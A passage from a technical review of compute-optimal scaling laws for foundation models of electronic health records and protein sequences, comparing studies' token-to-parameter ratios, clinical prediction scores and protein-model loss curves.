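D/N = (Q/P)^(1/α)

The exponent 1/α magnifies small changes in Q/P. With α = 1/3, close to the values for text, cutting Q by a factor of 2.4 relative to P lowers the best ratio 13-fold. A moderate improvement in how much a model learns from each token could therefore account for the entire drop.

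The agreement between the exponents is also weaker evidence than it looks. Because the two exponents must add up to about 1, the studies agree on only one independent number, and the second study estimated it from a tenfold range of budgets, narrower than the range on MIMIC-IV. Czech and colleagues describe another way the exponents can stay the same while the ratio changes. If a sweep tests model sizes that are not centred on the true best size, its estimate of the best size may be off by the same factor at every budget, or by a factor that changes as the budget grows. A constant factor shifts the ratio without changing the exponent.

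### One budget at both ratios

Suppose that a hospital network has 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for training. Under C = 6ND, the two ratios give very different plans.

| | 1,000 tokens per parameter | 75 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1 billion parameters | 3.7 billion parameters |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 274 billion |
| Average history in that study | 1,280 tokens | 1,685 tokens |
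| Patients needed for a single pass | 780 million | 163 million |

The first plan needs more than twice the roughly 300 million patients in Cosmos. The second needs fewer patients than Epic's training set already contains. If the first ratio is right, patient data are the bottleneck, but if the second is right, the money should go to a larger model.

Epic's own training runs followed the same pattern. The largest Comet model, Comet-L, has 1 billion parameters and trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, using 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 12.5 passes over its 136 billion tokens of training data. Nobody has checked whether repeated patient records lose value at the rate Muennighoff and colleagues measured on web text, but if they do, those passes were equivalent to training on about 1.2 trillion new tokens. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, one pass over the Comet data is enough for only 136 million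 parameters.

For Curiosity-0826-4B, Nagarathnam and colleagues estimated that clinical predictions would match those of Comet-L at a loss of about 1.0, then used their fitted law to convert that loss into a compute budget. The model had 4.3 billion parameters and trained on 320 billion tokens, or 1.1 passes through the data, using 1.14 × 10²² FLOP. That was slightly less compute than Comet-L used, with over four times the parameters and less than a fifth of the tokens. They then doubled the amount of patient history the model could read at once and trained it on another 436 billion tokens. This brought the total to about 176 tokens per parameter, well past the compute-optimal ratio. The extra training let the model handle longer histories, a benefit that an isoFLOP curve at a fixed history length doesn't measure.

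Training at the wrong ratio wastes compute but isn't disastrous. If the best ratio is 75, and the penalties for limited model size and limited data both shrink with an exponent of 1/3, training at 1,000 raises the loss above the floor by about 9%. Training at 75 would reach the same loss with about 40% less compute. Because the loss changes so little near the best ratio, two careful studies could give very different estimates of it.

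### What changed between the two studies

Nagarathnam and colleagues credit the lower ratio to better hyperparameters (the settings developers choose before training) and better training code. They searched over the learning rate, batch size and the model's width relative to its depth. They also replaced a data loader that read files in order with one that mixes records from different files, so each batch is more varied.

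Batch size is a plausible explanation. A batch is the group of sequences a model reads between adjustments to its parameters, and Waxler and colleagues fixed it at 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. At that size, a model with 100 million parameters gets about 24,000 adjustments when trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter, but only 1,800 when trained on 75. Larger models in the sweep may therefore have done badly because they had too few adjustments, which would have looked like a need for more data in the fit. Neither study tested this explanation.

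Nagarathnam and colleagues report that each change to the recipe lowered the loss at a fixed model size. That shows that the recipe improved, but not that the best ratio between model size and data changed. If a change lowers the loss equally at every model size, the best model size for a given compute budget stays the same.

The data changed at the same time. The new corpus includes 49 million patients under 18, whom Comet left out, and adds vital signs, non-numeric test results and recorded deaths. The vocabulary roughly doubled to 14,704 tokens. Drug orders gained up to three tokens for details such as dose and frequency. Patients with no recorded death now have a run of six-month tokens after their last event, and these tokens are probably easy to predict. Laboratory results are now sorted into 30 bins, which separate extreme values more finely than the previous 10 equally full bins.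 A model that predicted only from the overall distribution of a test's results would have a loss of 2.3 nats on the old bins and about 2.9 on the new ones, even with the same information about the patient. For this reason, Nagarathnam and colleagues did not compare losses between the two versions.

In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, the best ratio depended on the notation used for molecules, and for four notations it fell as compute grew. A new way of writing down patient histories could likewise have changed the health-record ratio, even with the same training code.

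The ratio and exponent have been steadier on text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, about half of Hoffmann's 20, with several methods of selecting web text and no clear trend with compute. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) estimates that ideal tuning for every model size and budget would shift the text exponent by less than 0.032. Better tuning can thus leave an exponent almost unchanged, as in the Cosmos studies. But the twofold difference between careful text studies is much smaller than the 13-fold drop, so either the Comet recipe was unusually far from the best one or the new data account for part of the drop.

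Waxler and colleagues note that the MIMIC-IV result closely matches the figure of 1,000, but the two studies are not independent. Five of the six people who wrote the MIMIC-IV study also worked on Comet, which used the same approach to scaling and a similar token scheme. Sun and colleagues used a different recipe and different tokens, and found 25 or fewer. I think the figure of 1,000 reflects how the MIMIC-IV and Comet teams trained their models more than it reflects medical data. Even 75 is several times the ratio for text, and another round of tuning might lower it further.

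Sweeps with the old recipe on the new corpus and the new recipe on the old tokens would separate the causes, but Nagarathnam and colleagues report neither. Until someone runs both sweeps, a developer with a different set of records should measure the ratio again instead of copying either number.

### Predicting larger runs

Nagarathnam and colleagues left one run out of their fits, a model of 562 million parameters trained with 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is 24 times their largest fitted budget, so the run tests how well the fits extrapolate. They mark it with a star on their plots of the fitted laws but do not report its loss or the prediction error, so it offers little support for the fit. It also could not have confirmed the ratio, because finding the model size with the lowest loss requires training several sizes at the same budget. The 4.3-billion-parameter model relied on a much longer extrapolation,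 to about 1,100 times the largest fitted budget.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, do publish prediction errors, but for a different kind of patient data. They trained more than 100 models on up to 36.3 million hours of physiological waveforms, which are continuous body signals such as heart tracings. Their scaling law directly predicts clinical error, measured as 1 minus AUROC, where AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The law's predictions were off by an average of 0.5% at scales held out of the fit, and 0.9% when extrapolated to the largest model, which has 2.1 billion parameters.

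Their compute-optimal split is also far from the four above. With ten times the compute, the model should be only 1.2 times larger but train on 8.2 times as many hours of signal, giving exponents of about 0.08 and 0.91. Part of the difference may come from the target, since the split that minimises clinical error need not minimise training loss. Starting from 25 million parameters and 4.8 million hours, their law also predicts that a model twice as large needs 51.8% fewer hours to perform equally well. Total compute then falls by about 4%, so at that scale a developer short of recordings could use a larger model without using more compute.

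## Health records: limited patients and the quality of clinical predictions

A developer who runs out of patients can still repeat the records or enlarge the model, and Zhang and colleagues did both with the MIMIC-IV hospital records. They used the models to predict whether a patient leaving hospital would return within 30 days. AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.679 with 1 million parameters to 0.740 with 9 million. Models with 28 million or more parameters all scored between 0.739 and 0.747.

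Validation loss also stalled, at about 0.85 for all the large models, so the plateau in prediction quality doesn't show that lower loss had stopped helping. Zhang and colleagues trained each large model until its validation loss began to rise, a sign that it was memorising its training patients. They blame a shortage of data, but they used only one dataset size, so their experiment can't test that explanation.

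### Varying the number of patients

Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, also varied the data. They trained their model, RAVEN, on the records of about 900,000 of the 1.29 million patients in a dataset from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Those records contain roughly 430 million tokens, only 1.6 times as many as MIMIC-IV. Given the date of a patient's next visit, RAVEN predicts that visit's codes as a set, because codes within a visit have no meaningful order.

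The team trained more than 80 models, in eight sizes from 0.69 million to 849 million parameters, on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training patients. Each run continued until validation loss stopped improving, which took 10 to 20 passes over the data. For every amount of data, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased.

The largest models on this U-shaped curve did badly because they overfitted. IsoFLOP curves have a similar shape, but there the largest models do badly because a fixed compute budget limits them to too few tokens, and Gao and colleagues set no such budget. The best size was 47 million parameters for the three smaller datasets and 144 million for the full one. These are adjacent sizes among the eight tested, so the experiment shows that more patients support a larger model but is too coarse to estimate a scaling exponent.

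The training recipe may also explain part of the overfitting. The main RAVEN model used a weight decay of 0.01. Kim and colleagues needed 3.2 for their largest text models, and with that setting their loss kept falling as the models grew. Gao and colleagues found that loss on the full dataset was still falling at the largest model sizes when they gave repeated diagnoses less weight in training.

They then tested how well the models predicted new diagnoses of seven conditions, including dementia, heart failure and prostate cancer, without training them on labelled examples. The table gives the average AUROC across the seven conditions.

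| Share of training patients | Model size | AUROC, 2 years ahead | AUROC, 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47 million | 0.755 | 0.723 |
| 25% | 47 million | 0.771 | 0.739 |
| 50% | 47 million | 0.764 | 0.740 |
| 100% | 47 million | 0.775 | 0.749 |
| 100% | 144 million | 0.780 | 0.752 |

With the model size held at 47 million parameters, ten times as many patients raised the five-year score by 0.026. The trend is real but noisy, because the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.014 either side of each five-year score, and the two-year score fell when the share of data used rose from 25% to 50%. Pancreatic cancer makes up a seventh of each average, and only 39 patients in the five-year test developed it.

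Model size mattered much less. On the full dataset, the five-year score was 0.748 with 2.8 million parameters and 0.755 with 849 million. The smaller model's vocabulary table, which has 64 numbers for each of 42,337 codes, takes up 2.7 million of its parameters. That leaves about 100,000 for the network itself, so a tiny network can score almost as well as a much larger one on these tests. Gao and colleagues conclude that a hospital would gain more from data on additional patients than from a larger model, and their results support that. They also describe performance as declining beyond 144 million parameters, but the two larger models had slightly higher five-year scores.

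### Borrowing patients from another country

A hospital that has already trained on all its own patients' records could add records from elsewhere, if the codes can be matched. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a 160-million-parameter model on three mixtures of records, using 6 billion tokens each time. They then fine-tuned each version to predict 11 chronic diseases in US patients. Sensitivity in the table is the share of future cases the model catches when it wrongly flags 1% of the patients who don't develop the disease.

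| Pretraining data | Average AUROC | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 34.3% |
| 6 billion Taiwanese tokens, no repeats | 0.898 | 36.6% |
| 100 million US tokens, repeated 60 times | 0.910 | 39.0% |
| 100 million US tokens, repeated 30 times, plus 3 billion Taiwanese tokens | 0.912 | 40.2% |

Training on a small US dataset repeated 60 times gave better predictions than training on 6 billion new Taiwanese tokens, so local records were far more useful per token. Mixing the two did best overall, but only by 0.002 in AUROC, and for kidney cancer the mixture did worse than US data alone (0.838 against 0.861). These results support a narrower claim than Sun and colleagues' conclusion that matched data from a second country are more useful than repeated data from one.

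The repeated-data formula from web text suggests why the mixture could do better. Under that formula, 60 passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over 16 times as much unique data, and 30 passes are equivalent to 14 times as much. Halving the number of passes therefore loses little and frees half of the training budget for new records. However, the US dataset was artificially small, and the benefit of foreign records would probably shrink for a hospital with billions of tokens of its own.

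### From loss to clinical scores

Waxler and colleagues made the most direct test of whether lower loss improves clinical predictions. They took their three Comet models, along with earlier saved versions of the two smaller ones. They plotted each version's training loss against its scores on hospital readmission, complications of type 2 diabetes, and the events recorded during single visits. The points followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which can be written as

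score = s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

L is the training loss, s₀ is the score of a poorly trained model, and s₁ is the ceiling. The score rises fastest as the loss falls past m, and k sets how sharp the rise is. The same drop in loss can therefore raise the score a lot on one task and barely at all on another, depending on how far L is from each task's m. Waxler and colleagues found that both the midpoint m and the steepness k differed between tasks.

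The fit excluded the largest model, Comet-L, so that it could be used to check the curve. Performance on most tasks had not levelled off, which is encouraging for further scaling but means that the data barely constrain estimates of the maximum performance. Zhang and colleagues likewise found a strong correlation between validation loss and clinical scores on MIMIC-IV. Such a curve holds only for the particular method used to turn charts into tokens.

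### Comparison with models built for one task

A hospital can already train an ordinary statistical model to predict readmissions. Waxler and colleagues therefore trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small decision rules, on up to 5 million labelled patient histories per task. They also trained transformers from scratch on some tasks. Comet was given no labelled examples. The table compares Comet with the best of these supervised models on selected tasks. PR-AUC measures precision, the share of flagged patients who develop the condition, averaged over the possible thresholds for flagging them.

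| Prediction | Measure | Best supervised model | Comet-S (62 million) | Comet-M (119 million) | Comet-L (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | AUROC | 0.717 | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.770 |
| Length of hospital stay | Average error, days (lower is better) | 3.34 | 3.09 | 3.01 | 2.85 |
| Heart attack within a year, in patients treated for high cholesterol | AUROC | 0.855 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
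| First heart attack within two years, general population | AUROC | 0.852 | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.801 |
| First heart attack within two years, general population | PR-AUC | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| HbA1c, a blood-sugar test | Average error, percentage points (lower is better) | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.21 |

Comet-L predicted readmissions, length of stay and the number of future visits well. It did worse than the supervised models on all eight outcomes for patients with hyperlipidaemia (high levels of fat in the blood), and Waxler and colleagues could not explain why. Its AUROC was also lower than theirs for five of six new diagnoses in the general population, though its PR-AUC was higher for all six.

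Some of Comet's largest advantages depend on how the team set up the comparison. For example, Comet-L predicted pancreatic cancer among patients with various liver, bile-duct and pancreatic diseases with an AUROC of 0.818, while the supervised model's was 0.481, no better than guessing. The supervised model was trained to find pancreatic cancer among patients with every kind of illness, which is a different problem from telling similar diseases apart.

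The RAVEN results are also mixed. Gao and colleagues compared RAVEN with a model they had pretrained on the same patients and fine-tuned for each disease. RAVEN's average AUROC was slightly higher two years ahead (0.780 against 0.767) and slightly lower five years ahead (0.752 against 0.757). Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned models beat decision trees on US patients by 0.043 in average AUROC at 160 million parameters and by 0.064 at 2.4 billion. On Taiwanese patients, the same increase in size left AUROC at 0.95 but raised PR-AUC from 0.715 to 0.757.

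### What 2.2 times the compute bought

Curiosity-0826-4B, Comet's successor, used 2.2 times as much training compute as Comet-L. Nagarathnam and colleagues report that AUROC for readmission rose from 0.772 to 0.799, and that the average error in length of stay fell from 2.85 days to 2.77. Predictions of laboratory values improved most, with error falling by 32% for HbA1c and by 18% to 46% for three cholesterol measures. If those reductions are applied to Comet-L's earlier errors, Curiosity would be more accurate than the supervised models on all four tests, though only narrowly on two.

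Predictions of new diagnoses hardly improved. AUROC rose by 0.2% to 1.9% for five conditions and fell by 1.7% for asthma. Even a 1.9% rise would leave the AUROC for heart attack at about 0.82, well below the supervised model's 0.852.

Judging by the earlier models, such a small change was to be expected. Comet-L used about 210 times as much compute as Comet-S, but its average AUROC over the same six conditions was only 0.023 higher. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount, 2.2 times the compute should add about 0.003. At that rate, scaling is a very inefficient way to improve predictions of new disease.

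Predictions of laboratory values improved far more than compute alone would suggest, probably in large part because the model represents those values differently. Comet's coarse bins could put mildly and critically high results together, and the model had to guess a value within the bin. Curiosity has finer bins and a longer history to read, and it receives each result at the time it became available. Nagarathnam and colleagues did not test these changes separately from model size, so the gain can't be attributed to scale.

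### Recurring diagnoses

Chronic conditions complicate both the loss and the clinical scores because doctors record them at visit after visit. Suppose a clinic enters a heart-failure code at 100 visits, and at 90 of them the patient's chart already contains it. A program that only copies old diagnoses would find 90% of the codes but predict none of the new cases. A language model can lower its loss by copying in the same way, which also raises a score that counts old and new diagnoses together.

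Waxler and colleagues checked for this by comparing Comet with a baseline that fills each visit with the patient's past events. For diagnoses at office visits, Comet-L had a PR-AUC of 0.548, compared with 0.098 for the baseline, so Comet was doing much more than copying. But the score includes repeated codes, so it doesn't measure how well Comet predicts new ones. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem in their disease tests by excluding patients whose input history contained the condition. They also excluded anyone diagnosed within a year of the prediction, since doctors might already have been investigating those patients.

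During training, researchers gave a diagnosis code that had already appeared c times in a patient's history a weight of 0.5^c, down to a fixed minimum, so a first diagnosis counted fully and one that had appeared three times before counted an eighth as much. They then calculated the share of patients with a condition whom the model flagged no later than the first recorded diagnosis. For heart attacks, that share nearly doubled under a stronger version of the weighting, while the score over all diagnoses, new and repeated, tended to fall. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have chosen the model that gave fewer early warnings.

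The weighting had much less effect on how well the model ranked patients by risk of new disease. Average AUROC rose from 0.772 to 0.780 at two years and from 0.751 to 0.752 at five. Leaving patients who already have the condition out of the test therefore seems more important than changing the training objective.

### How many futures to simulate

Comet estimates a patient's risk of an event as the share of simulated futures that contain it. With 20 futures, the estimate can only be a multiple of 5%, which is far too coarse for rare diseases. If one patient has a 1% risk and another has 3%, there is a 44% chance that neither patient's 20 futures include the disease, so both get an estimate of zero. With 64 futures each, that chance falls to about 7%.

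These ties may explain why Comet-L had the better PR-AUC but the worse AUROC for most new diagnoses. PR-AUC depends mainly on the patients at the top of the ranking, whose futures often contain the disease. AUROC also depends on the order of the many low-risk patients, where the ties occur. Waxler and colleagues used 60 futures per patient in these tests and suggest that rare conditions may need more. Scores on most tasks levelled off at around 64 futures, but scores for new diagnoses were especially sensitive to the number of futures. The sigmoid curves came from only 20 futures per patient, so they probably understate what each model could achieve at a given loss.

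RAVEN makes predictions without sampling. Gao and colleagues add a marker for a date two or five years ahead, and the model scores each disease code in a single calculation. They also trained three simulation-based models on the same records. With 64 simulated futures per patient, these had average two-year AUROCs of 0.626 to 0.662, compared with RAVEN's 0.780, and increasing this to 256 did not close the gap for any condition. Comet's simulations did much better on its own tests, so these results don't rule out simulation in general, but they do show that the prediction method can matter more than a large increase in model size.

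RAVEN's raw scores rank patients but are not reliable probabilities. After Gao and colleagues adjusted the scores using a separate set of patients, the average gap between predicted and actual risk at two years fell from 1.3 percentage points to about 0.1.

### Tests at other hospitals and in real care

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on a random 10% of patients from the hospital network that supplied its training data. Two of the other teams used EHRSHOT, a public set of records from 6,739 patients at Stanford Medicine. This is a harder test because Stanford codes its records differently.

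Gao and colleagues could use only about 25% of the rows in the Stanford data, and RAVEN received no Stanford training examples. It scored close to the best supervised model for new diagnoses of high blood pressure (0.705 against 0.718) but well below it for pancreatic cancer (0.786 against 0.885). With the full set of labelled examples, the best supervised model outscored RAVEN on all six conditions. The lupus test had only 20 positive cases, and RAVEN's confidence interval ran from 0.661 to 0.872.

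Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1 to 128 positive Stanford examples per condition. Their 160-million-parameter model beat a similarly sized model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients at nearly every number of examples, and their 2.4-billion-parameter model did even better. This is the best evidence among these studies that a larger health-record model keeps its advantage at a new hospital.

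All five studies used past patient records, and none tested whether the predictions helped patients. A model with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Gao and colleagues found that among the 1% of cases RAVEN ranked most at risk of pancreatic cancer within five years, fewer than 1 in 100 were diagnosed with it. For heart failure, the figure was 35 in 100.

Waxler and colleagues add that some of Comet's early warnings may reflect tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected the disease. In 2026, Nagarathnam and colleagues still called for prospective studies, which would run the model on current patients and follow what happens to them.

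## Proteins: how training loss falls with scale

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. Databases hold billions of these strings, so protein researchers can add far more data than a hospital can. A protein language model learns to predict the letters of natural sequences. Evolution has removed most sequences that don't work, so the letters to which a model gives high probability tend to be ones that allow the protein to work.

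Researchers in this field often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. It is the number of equally likely amino acids the model is effectively choosing between. Guessing uniformly among the 20 amino acids gives a perplexity of 20, and knowing only how common each one is lowers it to about 18.

### Two training objectives

A next-letter model predicts each letter of a sequence from the letters before it, as the health-record models do with codes, so it can generate new proteins. A masked model is given the whole sequence with some letters hidden, typically 15%, and predicts them from the letters on both sides. Biologists mostly use masked models to analyse existing proteins.

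A next-letter model and a masked model can have the same loss and still differ in how well they predict protein structure. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared a next-letter model of 7.2 billion parameters with a masked model of 880 million, both with a validation loss of 1.98. The masked model was much better at predicting which amino acids touch in the folded protein, although it was trained with less than a tenth of the compute.

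### Repeating a small database

When Cheng and colleagues did this work, groups usually trained on one database many times over. ESM-2, a family of masked models from Meta with up to 15 billion parameters, made about 45 passes over 65 million sequences from UniRef, a public collection. Most groups use the UniRef50 version, which keeps one representative from each cluster of sequences that are at least 50% identical. Increasing ESM-2 from 3 billion to 15 billion parameters had improved it only marginally.

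Cheng and colleagues trained models of 150 million and 3 billion parameters on about 15 billion tokens of UniRef50, repeating the data about 13 times so that each model saw 200 billion tokens. Among models that predict the next letter, the larger one did little better. The masked model with 3 billion parameters overfitted severely. Three ways of shuffling the repeated data all ended in overfitting.

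Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to context. A masked model is given the letters on both sides of a hidden one, which can be enough to identify a protein from its training data and reproduce the memorised letter, whereas a next-letter model has little context near the start of a sequence. Random masking makes memorising harder, because each pass hides different letters, but it didn't prevent it here. Under the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to web text, 13 passes over a dataset would be equivalent to one pass over about nine times as much unique data, but the formula doesn't allow for overfitting.

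The training recipe may be part of the cause. Cheng and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, far below the 3.2 that worked best for Kim's largest text models. They also left out dropout, which discourages memorising by randomly switching off parts of the network. They report no tests with stronger weight decay, so the experiment can't show how much more a model could have learned from the 15 billion tokens.

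### Adding sequences from the environment

Cheng and colleagues instead added 141 billion tokens of mostly metagenomic sequences to 53 billion from UniRef, for a total of 194 billion tokens in 939 million sequences. Metagenomics is the sequencing of all the DNA in a sample of seawater, soil or gut contents, including DNA from organisms that nobody has grown in a laboratory. Software then predicts the proteins that the DNA encodes. With the combined data, the 3-billion-parameter masked model no longer overfitted, and its predictions for unfamiliar proteins improved.

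Metagenomic sequences tend to be shorter and may be of lower quality. As a check, the team trained two models with 85 million parameters, one only on UniRef and the other only on metagenomic sequences. The metagenomic model had a higher loss, but the two did about equally well at predicting contacts and classifying protein shapes.

The raw token count still overstates the variety, because more than half of the tokens (103 billion) come from cluster members, which are relatives of the representatives already in the dataset.

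### Dividing compute between model size and sequences

Cheng and colleagues trained more than 300 models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. They used about 260 of them for isoFLOP fits at seven budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP, a much wider range than any of the health-record sweeps covered.

| Data and objective | Exponent for size | Exponent for tokens | Best size with 10× compute | Best tokens with 10× compute |
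|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins, masked (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.776 | 0.230 | 6.0× | 1.7× |
| Proteins, next letter (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.578 | 0.422 | 3.8× | 2.6× |
| Text (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4× | 1.9× |
| Text (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1× | 3.2× |

Next-letter protein models come fairly close to Hoffmann's equal split between model size and training data. Masked models look more like Kaplan's early result for text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced that result largely to the learning-rate schedule, but this explanation doesn't apply here because Cheng and colleagues gave every run its own full schedule.

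The size exponent for masked models has a different weakness. Cheng and colleagues excluded any model that would have needed more than 200 billion tokens, which at 10²¹ FLOP rules out everything below about 830 million parameters. Their fit puts the best size at that budget at about 1.2 billion, and their list of designs has only one size between the two, 880 million, so a single model determines the shape of the curve below its minimum. Czech and colleagues showed that fits of this kind misestimate the minimum when the model sizes are badly centred around it. The coefficients Cheng and colleagues list for Hoffmann's three-term formula imply an exponent of 0.70 for masked models, somewhat below the 0.776 from isoFLOP curves. For next-letter models the two methods agree.

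Because the exponents are unequal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends heavily on the compute budget. The isoFLOP fits give a ratio that falls, between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP, from about 5,000 to about 110 for masked models and from about 160 to about 55 for next-letter models. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter used for text would have been far off for a small masked model and much less so for a large one.

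Loss also changes little near the best model size. At a fixed budget, a model could be 80% larger or 40% smaller than the best size and still have a loss within 0.01 of the minimum. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) found the same for molecules written as text. Its size exponent was 0.69, but using 20 tokens per parameter came within 1% of the best loss at every budget.

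### How fast the loss falls

Cheng and colleagues also fitted the loss itself as a power of compute, without a floor. The exponents were 0.027 for next-letter models and 0.034 for masked ones, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by 6% for next-letter models and 7.5% for masked ones. Kaplan's figure for text, also fitted without a floor, is 11%. In Cheng's fits, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers next-letter loss from about 2.7 to 2.2 and masked loss from about 2.5 to 2.0.

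Proteins may seem to scale worse than text mainly because their loss has a higher floor, the level that scaling can't get below. When the formula includes this floor, the coefficients for next-letter prediction imply a compute exponent of 0.21, above Hoffmann's 0.15 for text. Those coefficients also put the floor near 2.1 nats, so at 10²¹ FLOP further scaling could remove only about 0.14 of the loss.

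That floor is doubtful because the 7.2-billion-parameter model later reached a loss of 1.98, although the validation data may have differed. The fit also looks weak. Its constants for model size and data ended within about 3% of the fitting program's starting values, which suggests that the training runs hardly constrained them.

### Testing the split on larger models

Cheng and colleagues tested their rules by training two new models with the same compute as two well-known ones, but splitting it differently between model size and training data. The 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 had trained on 1 trillion tokens, while the new masked model had 10.7 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion. The new model scored higher on six of eight practical tasks, tied on one and did worse on one. The new next-letter model had 7.2 billion parameters, against 6.4 billion for its counterpart, ProGen2-xlarge.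 It generated more varied proteins, and a structure-prediction program gave them a confidence score of 78.7 out of 100, against 74.3 for ProGen2-xlarge's.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of how compute is split between model size and training length, because the new models also had more diverse training data. A closer test used the new data and the same compute for both models. A masked model with 2.8 billion parameters made about five passes over the data and reached a perplexity of 10.33 on unfamiliar proteins, while the 10.7-billion-parameter model made 1.4 passes and reached 10.21. The smaller model takes far less compute to run, and Cheng and colleagues suggest it as a reasonable alternative.

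They also found that a masked model does better if about a fifth of its compute goes to next-letter training first. In a model with 470 million parameters, this raised the contact-prediction score from 0.78 to 0.80. Mixing the two objectives within a batch made both worse.

### The small model that nearly matched the giants

Serrano, Ciudad and Molina were much more pessimistic in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024). They trained masked models with 5 million to 650 million parameters on 6.5 billion to 20.8 billion tokens of UniRef50, in a single pass. All the models levelled off at a training loss of about 2.4. One model with 35 million parameters, trained for an hour on a single GPU, reached a perplexity of 11.43 on held-out proteins, compared with published figures of 10.98 for ESM-2 with 15 billion parameters and 10.81 for xTrimoPGLM with 100 billion.

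The comparison is poorly controlled. Serrano and colleagues tested their own model on 8,000 sequences from UniRef50 but copied the other two figures from the paper that introduced xTrimoPGLM, so differences between the test sets could be as large as the gap between the models. The gap is also larger than it looks. The difference between perplexities of 11.43 and 10.81 is 0.056 nats per letter, or 18 nats over a protein of 325 letters, the average length in their data.

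Their scaling fits are unusable. One fit gave size and token exponents of 0.27 and 0.71, which is nearly Cheng's masked result with the two exponents swapped, and another gave a negative dataset size. A third put the best model for 10¹⁷ FLOP at 50.6 billion parameters. Under C = 6ND, that budget is enough to train a model that size on only about 330,000 tokens, or roughly 1,000 proteins.

The plateau may still be real for unfamiliar proteins. Cheng's 10.7-billion-parameter model used about 12,000 times the compute of Serrano's small one, and its perplexity on proteins with no detectable relatives in the older databases was 10.21. If the two test sets are similarly hard, the extra compute lowered the loss by only about 0.11 nats per letter. Cheng's masked models improved much more on validation sequences drawn from the same databases as the training data. Part of the gain from scaling therefore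 probably comes from better modeling of protein families already in the training data.

### ProGen3 and the supply of sequences

The 2024 studies used at most about 200 billion unique tokens. In 2025 Profluent, a US company that designs proteins, released ProGen3, a family of next-letter models with 112 million to 46 billion parameters. According to Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* (2025), the dataset contains 3.4 billion full-length proteins and 1.1 trillion tokens, and the largest model was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The models are sparse, meaning that each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the largest one uses less compute per token than an ordinary model of the same size. Cheng and colleagues had tried sparse models on a small scale and found nearly the same exponents as for ordinary ones, 0.57 and 0.74 for model size.

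Air Street Press' *Biology has scaling laws too* reports that ProGen3's validation loss fell predictably with compute, for proteins both near to and distant from the training data. The publisher is an investor in Profluent, which developed ProGen3. The claim about distant proteins matters most because the 2024 results were weakest there.

Profluent also had cells produce proteins generated by models of different sizes. In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, the paper on ProGen3, larger models generated viable proteins from a much wider range of families. Cells typically produced proteins from every model size at levels similar to natural ones from the same family, so scale increased variety more than reliability. Increasing model size from 339 million to 3 billion parameters raised the number of distinct proteins by 87%, and a further fifteenfold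 increase to 46 billion raised it by another 59%. Additional training on laboratory measurements also improved fitness prediction more in larger models.

Better training data can raise the share of generated proteins that cells produce more than a larger model can. In Microsoft's tests of its Dayhoff protein models, cells produced about 28% of the proteins generated by a 170-million-parameter model trained on UniRef, and 35.7% of those from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a larger dataset. The share reached 51.7% for a 170-million-parameter model that also trained on synthetic sequences designed to fit computer-generated protein shapes.

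Protein developers are not about to run out of sequences. Ali Madani, Profluent's founder, told Kahn (2025), in *Biotech startup Profluent says it has discovered AI ‘scaling laws’*, that the company had access to about 80 billion sequences from public and proprietary sources and expected to double that soon. At ProGen3's average length, those sequences would hold about 26 trillion tokens, though the total matters less than how many of the sequences are close relatives. If Cheng's next-letter law holds at larger scales, a compute-optimal model would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to use all of ProGen3's 1.1 trillion tokens once, nearly 400 times the largest compute budget in the fit.

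Biohub's *ESM3* paper describes the model as an order of magnitude larger than ESM-2 and presents it as evidence that biological understanding improves with scale. ESM3 trains on structure and function as well as sequence, so its loss can't be used to extend the loss curves for sequence-only models.

### Changing the alphabet

More recent work examines whether the slope depends on the 20 amino-acid letters. In *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation*, Pourmirzaei, Esmaili and colleagues (2026) replaced each amino acid with one of 4,096 learned codes. ESM-2 reads the whole protein, and a second network converts its output for each position into the nearest code, so the same amino acid can have different codes in different surroundings. A decoder recovers the original letters with 99.8% accuracy.

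The team trained next-token models of six sizes, from 18 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on each alphabet. The compute exponent was 0.020 for amino acids, so ten times the compute would cut the loss by 4.5%. For learned codes the exponent was 0.038, a cut of 8.4%. Similar codes for three-dimensional structure, on a different dataset, would give a cut of 10.7%, with an exponent of 0.049 that is close to Kaplan's figure for text.

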